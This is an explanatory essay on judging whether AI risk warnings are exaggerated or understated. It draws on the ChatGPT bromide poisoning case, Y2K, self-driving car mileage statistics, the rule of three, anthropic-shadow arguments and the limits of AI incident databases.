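# Judging whether AI risks are exaggerated or understated: what past harms can and cannot show

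## What it means for a risk to be exaggerated or understated

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) cover very different harms, from bad medical advice to human extinction. Some of these harms have happened and left records, but others have not happened, and perhaps never will, so nobody can count them. People on all sides of the debate accuse one another of exaggerating or understating the danger, which assumes that there is a correct level to compare a warning with. For a common harm, that level is roughly a count of cases, while for a harm without precedent it can only be the level that the evidence supported when the person spoke. In this sense, exaggerating a risk means putting it higher than the evidence supports, and understating it means putting it lower. What happened afterwards also helps in judging a warning, but often less than people expect.

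### Hazard, risk and incident

A medical case can illustrate most of the terms. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a 60-year-old man in Seattle who wanted a healthier substitute for table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He said it suggested sodium bromide, which he then used for three months. He came to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations, had roughly 230 times the normal level of bromide in his blood, and stayed for three weeks. When his doctors later asked the chatbot similar questions, it again suggested bromide, without a health warning. However, they never saw the man's own chat, and Newser's *He went to ChatGPT for health advice, ended up psychotic* adds that the suggested swap was probably meant for cleaning products.

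A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so. In this case, the hazard is a chatbot that sometimes suggests bromide, a poison, as a substitute for salt. *Risk* is the chance of a harm combined with how bad it would be, over a stated period. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with an ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it but a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in a liner. The liner is a safeguard, and safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness of a hazard as a safeguard, so a chemist who gets the bromide answer runs almost no risk from it.

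An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to actual harm. The poisoning is an incident if the patient remembered the chat correctly. A *near miss* is an event that could have led to harm but did not, for example if another user orders sodium bromide, then reads the label and throws it away. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also reserve "incident" for actual harm, but they place near misses under "AI hazards". Their list of harms includes copyright breaches and damage to a company's reputation, so a count of incidents on their definition takes in much more than injuries.

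*Exposure* is the amount of use, time or opportunity in which a harm could have occurred. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT. Over three months, that comes to about 3.6 billion person-days. Dividing one poisoning by 3.6 billion gives a misleadingly low rate, because the numerator counts only a case that doctors recognised and wrote up, and the denominator includes people who asked about unrelated problems such as back pain. The relevant exposure is limited to the far smaller group who ask what to use instead of salt and then act on the answer.

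A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a comparable set of past cases, so it depends on which cases count as comparable. Live Science notes that bromide, once a common medicine, accounted for 8% of admissions to psychiatric hospitals in the early twentieth century. A doctor then could start by assuming about an 8% chance that bromide was causing a patient's hallucinations. Today the starting estimate would be close to zero, though a doctor should raise it on learning that the patient had asked a chatbot about salt.

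The last term is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 chatbot answers a 5% chance of containing a dangerous error. If experts then find dangerous errors in about five answers, the reviewer is well calibrated, at least for 5% estimates. If they find them in twenty, the reviewer understated the risk.

### The parts of a risk claim

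Kaplan and Garrick say a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They write the answer as a list of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), each giving a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. They object to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and one certain death both equal one expected death, but hardly anybody would treat them as the same.

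People can check a public warning only if they also know who would be harmed, by when, and with what safeguards in place. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). His statement includes the harm, the victims and the date, but not the likelihood, because "could" fits one chance in a million as well as one in two. The same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the likelihood at about 10% within ten years. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, criticizes both men's scenarios, objecting that Coxon offered little detail on how it would happen. Jones also sees no evidence for AI that improves itself, which is the route behind Hubinger's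 figure. The assumed safeguards matter too, because a 10% chance if companies carry on as they are is a much milder claim than a 10% chance despite everyone's best efforts.

A claim can overstate one part of a risk and understate another. A reader who concludes from the bromide case that chatbots are putting large numbers of people in hospital has greatly overestimated the likelihood of harm. The same reader may underestimate the chance of a repeat by assuming that the fault was a one-off, even though the doctors got the same suggestion again.

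Reassurances can be mixed in the same way. ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, a 2023 essay from a technology-policy think tank, breaks the general fear of AI into twelve claims and argues that each is more manageable alone. The method is sound, but some of the answers have not held up well. The essay says that machine intelligence beyond the human level is a very long way off, if it comes at all, and that there is plenty of time to prepare. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) reports that three years later, amid accusations of plagiarism from mathematicians, OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. That makes the essay's timeline look much too long. It does not refute the essay's separate claim that humans would stay in control, which needs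 its own evidence.

No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of an early study of nuclear reactor safety said they would never trust it, because they worried about whatever its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point and add an "other" scenario to the list, which needs a probability like the rest. They also observe that the objection applies equally to every alternative, including doing nothing, so it is not by itself a reason to reject reactors.

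### Why one outcome rarely settles a probability

A probability can express how confident someone is that a one-time event will happen, even though nobody can repeat the event and count the outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick explain this using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability is exactly as confident that it will happen as they are that a coupon drawn from the basket will be numbered 100 or lower.

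Suppose a reader thinks it equally plausible that the true chance of some harm was 10% or 1%. If the harm does not occur, that is only weak evidence against the higher estimate. The result had a 90% chance under the first estimate and a 99% chance under the second, so the reader's confidence in the 10% figure should drop from 50% to about 48%. If the harm had occurred, that confidence should have risen to about 91%.

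Many warnings together are a better test than one. Twenty independent warnings at 10% each should yield about two events. But even if every probability is right, none of the events will happen about 12% of the time, and five or more will happen about 4% of the time. If none of the twenty happens, that is therefore mild evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. The evidence would be strong if there were fifty such warnings and no events, because accurate probabilities would produce that result only about once in 200 tries. These figures hold only if the warnings are independent. Twenty experts who each give a 10% chance of human extinction are forecasting the same event, so they count as one forecast, and twenty different warnings that all assume very fast progress in AI will tend to fail or come true together.

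Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave the US Weather Bureau a way to grade such records. In the form now usual, the *Brier score* takes each forecast, subtracts it from 1 if the event happened and from 0 if it did not, squares the difference, and averages the squares. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version runs from 0 to 2, because it adds up the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain".) A 10% warning scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event occurs. For the twenty warnings the scores come out like this:

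| Probabilities given to the twenty events | Score if two happen | Score if none happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for each | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 10% for each | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 30% for each | 0.130 | 0.090 |
| 60% for two (those that happen, if any do), 5% for the rest | 0.018 | 0.038 |

The exaggerator at 30% scores badly whether two events happen or none do. The person who dismissed every warning scores almost as well as the well-calibrated one when two events happen, and better when none do, so twenty cases can show little about rare events. The forecaster who could tell the dangerous cases from the harmless ones has by far the best score in the middle column. Brier likewise argues that weather forecasts need to do more than match observed frequencies, and that the most useful ones are near 0% or 100%. In Brier's ten trial forecasts of rain, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the older scale, where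 repeating the base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The Brier score has limits that matter for AI forecasts. Slides from NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, caution against comparing Brier scores across different samples, because the base rate alone shifts them. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.09 when one event in ten happens and a worse 0.25 when half do, with the same skill in both cases. The score also ignores severity, so it penalizes a forecaster no more for missing a catastrophe than for missing a rain shower. It also requires many settled questions, which forecasts of AI catastrophe, unlike forecasts of AI progress, cannot supply.

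### The preparedness paradox

Warnings also change what people do. If OpenAI retrains ChatGPT so that it never suggests bromide, and no further cases appear, someone may later conclude that the doctors overreacted. This is the *preparedness paradox*, in which successful preparation prevents harm and so makes the original warning look exaggerated.

The standard example is the millennium bug, or Y2K. Many older computer systems stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared they would fail when 1999 became 2000. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparation at about $300 billion. The date passed with only minor trouble. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2004), who had been among the doubters before the date, judged most of the spending unproductive or misdirected.

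Settling such a dispute requires asking what would have happened without the precautions. The obvious comparison is with those who took few. South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little and had no major problems. But according to an article in The Conversation, software makers had issued patches worldwide, which protected the unprepared too. This weakens the comparison but does not invalidate it, because the same article says that some faults were in hardware, which owners could fix only by replacing it.

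Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that the consultancy Gartner had expected around 30% of failures to come before 2000, as computers began to calculate with later dates. No serious incidents appeared during 1999, and the doubters predicted that even organisations that had done nothing would be fine. Their prediction held up, and it deserves more weight than an explanation found afterwards because they made it in advance. The fault was real, but the doubters seem to have been closer to the truth about how much work it justified.

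Without tests of this kind, anyone whose warning did not come true can use the paradox as an excuse. They can always say that the harm didn't happen because people acted, and sometimes they will be right.

### Two errors, and who pays for them

A *false alarm* is a warning that no harm follows, and its downside is the burden of the precautions. A *missed warning* is harm that people could have prepared for and did not. The two errors usually affect different people. If ChatGPT refuses all questions about diet, millions of users each lose a little because they would have got a decent answer, and few of them will notice. If it answers freely, a handful of people like the man in Seattle are badly harmed. With Y2K, the organisations that checked and replaced their systems paid for the precautions, while the customers who relied on those systems would have suffered much of the harm from a failure.

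A false alarm does not prove that a risk was exaggerated, because a precaution can cost far less than the loss it would avert. A precaution that costs $1 million and would avert a $20 million loss pays for itself, on average, at any probability above 5%. Someone who buys such protection sensibly may find that nineteen precautions out of twenty were unnecessary. Someone who put each of those dangers at 50% would have exaggerated. Deciding how weak the evidence can be before anyone acts on it is a further problem, called the evidence dilemma. Jones stresses that false alarms also do harm later, because after enough of them people no longer know which warnings to believe.

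### Reasons to overstate and to understate

AI companies have motives both to exaggerate risks and to understate them. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning of extinction also works as advertising, because it implies that the technology is powerful enough to handle routine office work. He accepts that the danger may be real and that the people who warn of it may not intend the effect. Yet the companies also gain when the public and regulators worry less. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, describes how the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and keep information about risk to themselves. Competition adds to the pressure. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches,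 quit and wrote that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects the theory that companies invented the fear of AI to sell products. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed and before he worked in technology. Several people gave up large sums to leave AI companies and speak out. This is good evidence against the theory, but weaker evidence that the fear is accurate. It also does not refute Serazio's milder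 point, because a sincere warning can still help to sell something.

Campaigners need attention and donations, and a frightening claim brings in both. They may also play down dangers that compete with their own cause. Jones, who writes for a group that campaigns on everyday harms such as copyright theft, treats talk of extinction as a distraction from them. People who fear extinction can be just as quick to dismiss concerns about copyright. Specialists may be misled by the cases they see. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, suggests that the experts who foresaw disaster in Y2K had spent their careers answering calls from clients in trouble, and so had seen a disproportionate number of troubled computer projects.

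Journalists favour the dramatic version of a story. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises the New York Post for sensationalising a drier case report about the man in Seattle. The same habit can also lead journalists to understate a risk, because a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone, or a harm that builds up slowly, gives an editor no event to report.

Officials who fear being blamed for panic will sound calm, and those who fear being blamed for a disaster will order precautions that somebody else pays for. Some do both. Three weeks before the year 2000, Anderson (1999) observed in *The Millennium Bug* that governments were telling citizens not to panic while drawing up panicky contingency plans in private. Many organisations that had spent fortunes checking their systems would not share their findings, so the people best placed to say whether the danger was real were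 keeping quiet.

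## What can be inferred when a harm has not yet happened

People who call an AI risk exaggerated often point out that the harm has never happened. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how many chances the harm has had to occur. After three years of light use without harm, the risk could still be almost any size, whereas a billion harmless uses can come close to ruling it out. The calculation is simple if every use carries the same risk, but harder when use is growing, when the system keeps changing, or when one rare event could do more damage than all the others together.

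### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system has the same probability *p* of causing some harm, independently of the other uses. The probability that *n* uses in a row pass without harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long clean record is very unlikely if *p* is high. Statisticians usually set the threshold at 5% and solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

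The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no events. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no events. The approximation is good once *n* passes about 30. Shorter records need the exact equation. With three years counted as three trials and no events, it excludes only yearly risks above 63%.

The bound is the highest rate of harm compatible with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. If experts check 300 of a chatbot's answers about medicines and find no dangerous errors, the rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 1 in 100. At a million such questions a day, that would mean 10,000 dangerous answers. The 300 answers can't show whether the true rate is that high, lower, or zero.

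### Miles driven and hours tested

Self-driving cars are the best-known application. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

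That is the easiest case, because it assumes perfect driving. Cars that sometimes kill people, as real ones will, need far more miles before anyone can measure their death rate or show that it is better than the human one. Kalra and Paddock worked out the distances for deaths and for two commoner outcomes, with the time their fleet of 100 would take:

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
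|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', with no events at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers' | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

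By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with eleven crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet happened, this record could not rule out a death rate 210 times the human one, although hardly anyone thought the cars were that dangerous. The lack of deaths was also partly due to the trained operators who nearly always sat behind the wheel, ready to take over.

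In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND study overlooks aerospace work from more than twenty years earlier. That work includes *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which considers a common requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This requirement is less strict than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

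Under their assumptions, an observer with no earlier opinion who sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it runs for a further *t* hours without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of completing another million. To have a 50% chance of completing a billion more hours, it must first run for a billion without failing, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years.

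Engineers can start with more confidence in a product if the method used to make it has worked before, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps less than one might hope. If a method has succeeded in all of its *n* past uses, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the ninth product still has a 10% chance of falling short. They also cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. No realistic test would find such a fault, but a million copies running continuously would hit it 200 times a year.

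Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their earlier argument still held, although computers had made testing much easier. Engineers can now simulate enormous amounts of use, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks each result as a pass or a failure is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, as later writers often assumed they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its builders can feasibly collect.

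### Updating on quiet years

Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian calculation includes what people believed before the record began. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views of an AI hazard. On the pessimistic view, the hazard has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, and on the optimistic view, 0.1%. Three years pass without a disaster. The chance of that was 0.9³, or 0.729, on the pessimistic view and 0.999³, or 0.997, on the optimistic one. Confidence in the pessimistic view should therefore fall from 50% to 0.729/(0.729 + 0.997), which is 42%. After ten years without a disaster it should be 26%, and after about 28 years, 5%.

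The result depends heavily on where a person starts, as the table shows for three people with different opinions.

| Initial confidence in the 10% view | After 3 quiet years | After 10 quiet years | After 10 quiet years, then a disaster in the 11th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 80% |
| 50% | 42% | 26% | 97% |
| 90% | 87% | 76% | 99.7% |

After ten years without a disaster, an optimist and a pessimist can reasonably disagree almost as much as before, because the evidence is too weak to bring their views together. A single disaster would do so at once, because the pessimist considers one 100 times as likely as the optimist does.

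The person in the middle row began by estimating about a 5% chance of disaster in the coming year. That estimate should fall to 4.3% after three years without a disaster, and to 2.7% after ten. A commentator who says after three years that events have refuted the warning is therefore claiming much more than the record supports, and so is a campaigner who says that the years without a disaster should not change the estimate at all.

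### When use keeps growing

The example counts every year equally, but an accident has many more chances to happen in a year of heavy use than in a year of light use. Suppose an AI tool handles 1 million tasks in its first year, and the number doubles each year. In four years it handles 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 million tasks, and none of them causes a certain kind of accident. In the fifth year it will handle 16 million, slightly more than in the first four years combined.

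By the rule of three, the accident rate could be as high as 3 in 15 million even after 15 million uses without an accident. At that rate, we would expect about three accidents in the fifth year, even if the tool became no more dangerous. As long as use keeps doubling, more accident-free years would not lower this upper bound on the next year's expected accidents, because each year's use roughly equals all previous use combined.

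The bound depends on how fast use is growing. If exposure multiplies by *g* every year over a long period, next year's exposure is about *g* − 1 times the total so far, and the bound is 3(*g* − 1) events. That is six events if use triples every year and 0.3 if it grows by 10% a year. These are upper limits, and the most likely number may still be zero. However, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no earlier opinion should expect a 50% chance of at least one failure whenever the coming exposure equals the past exposure.

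When use is growing, a record also contains less experience than its length suggests. If use doubles every year, about half of it falls in the latest year, so ten years of experience amount to only about two years at the current pace. If injuries also take a year to come to light, the clean record covers only the older half of the exposure, and the bound on the injuries that next year's use will cause rises from three to six.

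### When the system itself changes

Using a record without harm to estimate future risk assumes that the risk per use stays constant. With AI it rarely does, because companies release new models, connect them to new tools and sell them to new kinds of customer. After each change, it is unclear how much of the old record still applies.

Suppose a chatbot has handled 30 million conversations without a certain harm, and its maker then replaces the underlying model. The new version has handled 1 million, also without harm. If the old record fully applies to the new version, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 in 10 million conversations. If none of it applies, the bound is 1 in 333,000, or 31 times higher. Choosing between these figures requires a judgment, beyond the statistics, about how similar the two versions are. Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers have no good measure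 of similarity for software.

A repair can make a system's past record weaker evidence of its current safety. A fix may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make things. They see no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without trouble. But many fixes do work. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units as the engineers dealt with failures 40 to 130. A record that includes the early years can therefore make a system look more dangerous than it now is. The gains also took increasingly more testing, with total testing time rising from 22 to 70 times the average time to failure.

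Some changes create a new hazard. A chatbot that can only write text cannot delete a customer's files. If its maker then lets it operate customers' computers, only the time after that change counts as exposure to the hazard. Including the earlier years of harmless conversation is a common way to understate the risk.

### When the worst event dominates

A record can contain many small harms and still lack the rare one that accounts for most of the risk. Suppose a technology causes accidents costing $1 million every year and also has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected loss is $11 million a year. But a ten-year record has about a 90% chance of containing no billion-dollar accident, and an estimate based on such a record would be $1 million a year, which understates the expected loss by a factor of eleven.

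Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when extreme events are common enough to dominate the total. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates the idea with people's heights. If Americans' heights kept their present average but followed a heavy-tailed distribution, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them one by one would find long runs of tiny people and might conclude that everyone was tiny.

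Wars do follow such a distribution. Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000 to the 16.6 million of the Second World War. Among the larger ones, multiplying the death toll by ten makes a war of at least that size only about 3.4 times rarer. Many people believe the world has become more peaceful since 1945. Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. They began once every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, when only five began.

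To test whether this could be luck, Clauset kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical list. The simulated histories had no built-in trend toward less deadly wars, yet 62% of them contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one. The postwar pattern would have to last about another 100 years to count as a real change by the usual statistical standard, and only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all after 2003.

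Clauset's result excludes only a dramatic improvement and is compatible with a modest one. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, analysed the same wars using the sizes of all of them, not only the largest, and found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely in 1950. Clauset told Nautilus, in *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that alliances, trade and the spread of democracy do seem to make war less likely, and that a model including such causes might need less than a century of further peace to detect a change. Knowing why a danger should have fallen can thus partly make up for a short record.

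Years of small accidents cannot show whether AI harms are heavy-tailed, because the record would look much the same whether the worst possible accident is twice as bad as the usual one or a million times as bad. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the system controls and how far a failure could spread.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Human extinction is the extreme case, because anyone alive to check will find that it has never happened, however dangerous the world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that history therefore leads people to underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors, such as an asteroid impact or a giant volcanic eruption.

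One example from Ćirković and colleagues is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary planets. Each planet has a 50% chance of a giant eruption in some period, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and 50 of the 500 that do still have inhabitants afterwards. Somebody can therefore study the rocks on 550 planets, but only 50 of these, or 9%, show an eruption. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. The gap widens as eruptions become deadlier, and for events that nobody could survive, they say that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

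*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) replies that this argument leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors are much rarer on dangerous planets, so having survived is itself a reason to think that one's planet is safe. Suppose a million planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and a million calmer ones have a 1 in 11 chance. After eleven periods, about 1,400 of the dangerous planets and 391,000 of the calmer ones still have inhabitants. A survivor on a dangerous planet will typically find a record of only about one eruption. But of all the planets whose survivors find exactly one, about 540 are dangerous and 39,000 are calmer. Those survivors should conclude that eruptions probably happen about once in eleven periods, which matches their record.

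The dispute is over whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Supporters of the anthropic shadow treat survival like the catch from a fishing net with six-inch holes, which is no evidence about smaller fish. Thomas answers that this depends on how the net got those holes. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Thomas also imagines a Martian who reads the Earth's geological record. The Martian could have found everyone on Earth dead, but finds them alive, and Thomas argues that a human who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends estimating risk directly from the historical record, though it allows for a high chance of having missed something.

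Thomas's argument is more convincing because it uses all the evidence that survivors have. It assumes that people should trust ordinary probabilities even when the outcome determines how many observers exist, and Thomas expects others to dispute this. If the argument is right, the rule of three also applies to extinction. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes would be below roughly 1 in 67,000.

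That figure is no reason to worry less about AI, which did not exist for almost all of those years. The dispute also makes little practical difference for a hazard only a few years old. Someone might start by considering a 10% and a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction equally likely. After three years without extinction, they should give the higher figure a probability of 42% if Thomas is right, or still 50% if survival is not evidence.

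### When a clean record is strong evidence

A good way to test a warning is to work out how many events should already have happened if it were correct. If that number is *m*, the chance of having seen none is about *e*⁻ᵐ, which is 37% for one expected event, 5% for three and 0.005% for ten. A clean record is strong evidence against the warning when *m* is well above three, but almost no evidence when *m* is far below one. The quiet months of 1999 counted against the more pessimistic Y2K forecasts because those forecasts implied many early failures. By contrast, Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years implies only about 0.01 events per year, if the risk is spread evenly. A year without extinction is very weak evidence against that estimate, since Hubinger, like almost everyone else, expects one.

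The past use must also resemble the use being predicted. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability must be explicit. For an AI product, that means naming the version, the tasks, the tools it can operate and the safeguards around it. A clean record then supports predictions about that same arrangement, for an amount of future use small compared with past use. It supports a prediction about total damage only if something limits the damage from a single failure, such as a cap on the system's spending.

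Designers can also avoid needing such strong evidence. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, which told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that had to be safer than that also needed separate protection. Testing can plausibly support a figure of 1 in 10,000, because by the rule of three this takes only about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. Near misses can provide more data when the harm is too rare to count.

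Finally, a record with no harms is weak evidence of low risk unless somebody would have noticed the harm. If only a fraction *d* of events reaches the record, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of the injuries in car crashes go unreported, which raises the bound to 4/*n*. The correction could be much larger for harms from chatbots. If doctors trace a poisoning to a chatbot's advice in only one case out of a hundred, the bound rises to 300/*n*.

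## What databases of AI incidents record and what they miss

The share of harms that a record captures depends on who keeps it and how they learn of cases. Public records of AI harms consist mostly of news reports, which volunteers or software collect and group into incidents. The number of incidents therefore also depends on how much people use AI, what journalists cover and how each database groups the reports. A rising total alone cannot show that AI is becoming more dangerous, nor can a small one show that the danger is overblown, though commentators cite them as proof and either claim may be right.

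### How three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which launched in 2020, relies on volunteers to send in reports, usually news articles. Human editors decide whether each event qualifies and group all the reports about it under one numbered incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in stories they come across rather than searching systematically. The AIID accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so its incidents include unproven accusations and near misses.

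The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) collects and classifies reports mostly with software. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, labels each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. Because the software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, AIM may count an event again if a newspaper returns to the story a week later.

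The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AIID. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the AIID's reports and rates each incident on 13 types of harm, such as physical, financial and psychological, at five levels from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can count under several types, so the counts by type add up to more than the number of incidents. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. The tracker does not provide an independent count of incidents, and it omits any that the AIID missed.

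*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) used a copy of the AIID dated 27 July 2026, which held 1,597 incidents. About two months earlier, Mengesha and colleagues had found 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. AIM listed more than six times as many incidents as the AIID, although the two databases probably draw on much the same news.

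### Why a count is not a rate

Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The previous edition gave 149 for 2023, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). The count therefore rose by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

A yearly count is the product of three quantities: the amount of use, the harm per unit of use, and the share of harms that reaches the database. The 55% rise could come from any of them. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that AI use doubled in 2025 and the recorded share stayed the same. Harm per unit of use would then have changed by a factor of 1.55/2, or 0.78, which is a fall of 22%. Other assumptions, all equally hypothetical, give quite different answers:

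| Growth in use during 2025 | Change in the share of harms recorded | Implied change in harm per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | Up 29% |
| 55% | None | None |
| 100% | None | Down 22% |
| 100% | Up by a quarter | Down 38% |
| 100% | Down by half | Up 55% |

Nobody can tell from public data which row is right because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, figures on use are missing or secret for most kinds of AI harm. A falling rate of harm per use would not mean that fewer people were getting hurt. In the doubling example, 55% more people suffer harm even though each use has become safer.

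The yearly counts keep changing because the AI Incident Database's editors add old cases as they learn of them. In September 2026, they added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest local television had reported in 2022, and a knife attack in Zürich from October 2024. A later edition of the AI Index may therefore show a different rise for 2025.

### Which harms get in

Before a harm appears in a public database, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If each of these six filters let through half the harms that reached it, one in 64 would get into the database. The real proportions are unknown and vary enormously between harms. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user may pass every filter within a day. Mengesha and colleagues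 contrast this with a credit-scoring system that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the problem.

Stanford HAI likewise warns that the AIID leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to search English and Chinese news and found 54,386 incidents, over thirty times the AIID's total. Of the reports it grouped into incidents, 177,000 came from a licensed collection of Chinese news covering little more than two years, and 80,000 came from four years of English news. The Chinese collection consisted of negative stories about AI, so the difference does not show that AI is more harmful in China. The total of 54,386 is probably too high,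 because in a test the software split 351 known incidents into 476. If the same error applied throughout, the true number would be about 40,000, and some of those are potential harms that had not occurred. Even so, the AIID evidently holds a small fraction of the incidents newspapers have reported, and a smaller fraction of those that have happened.

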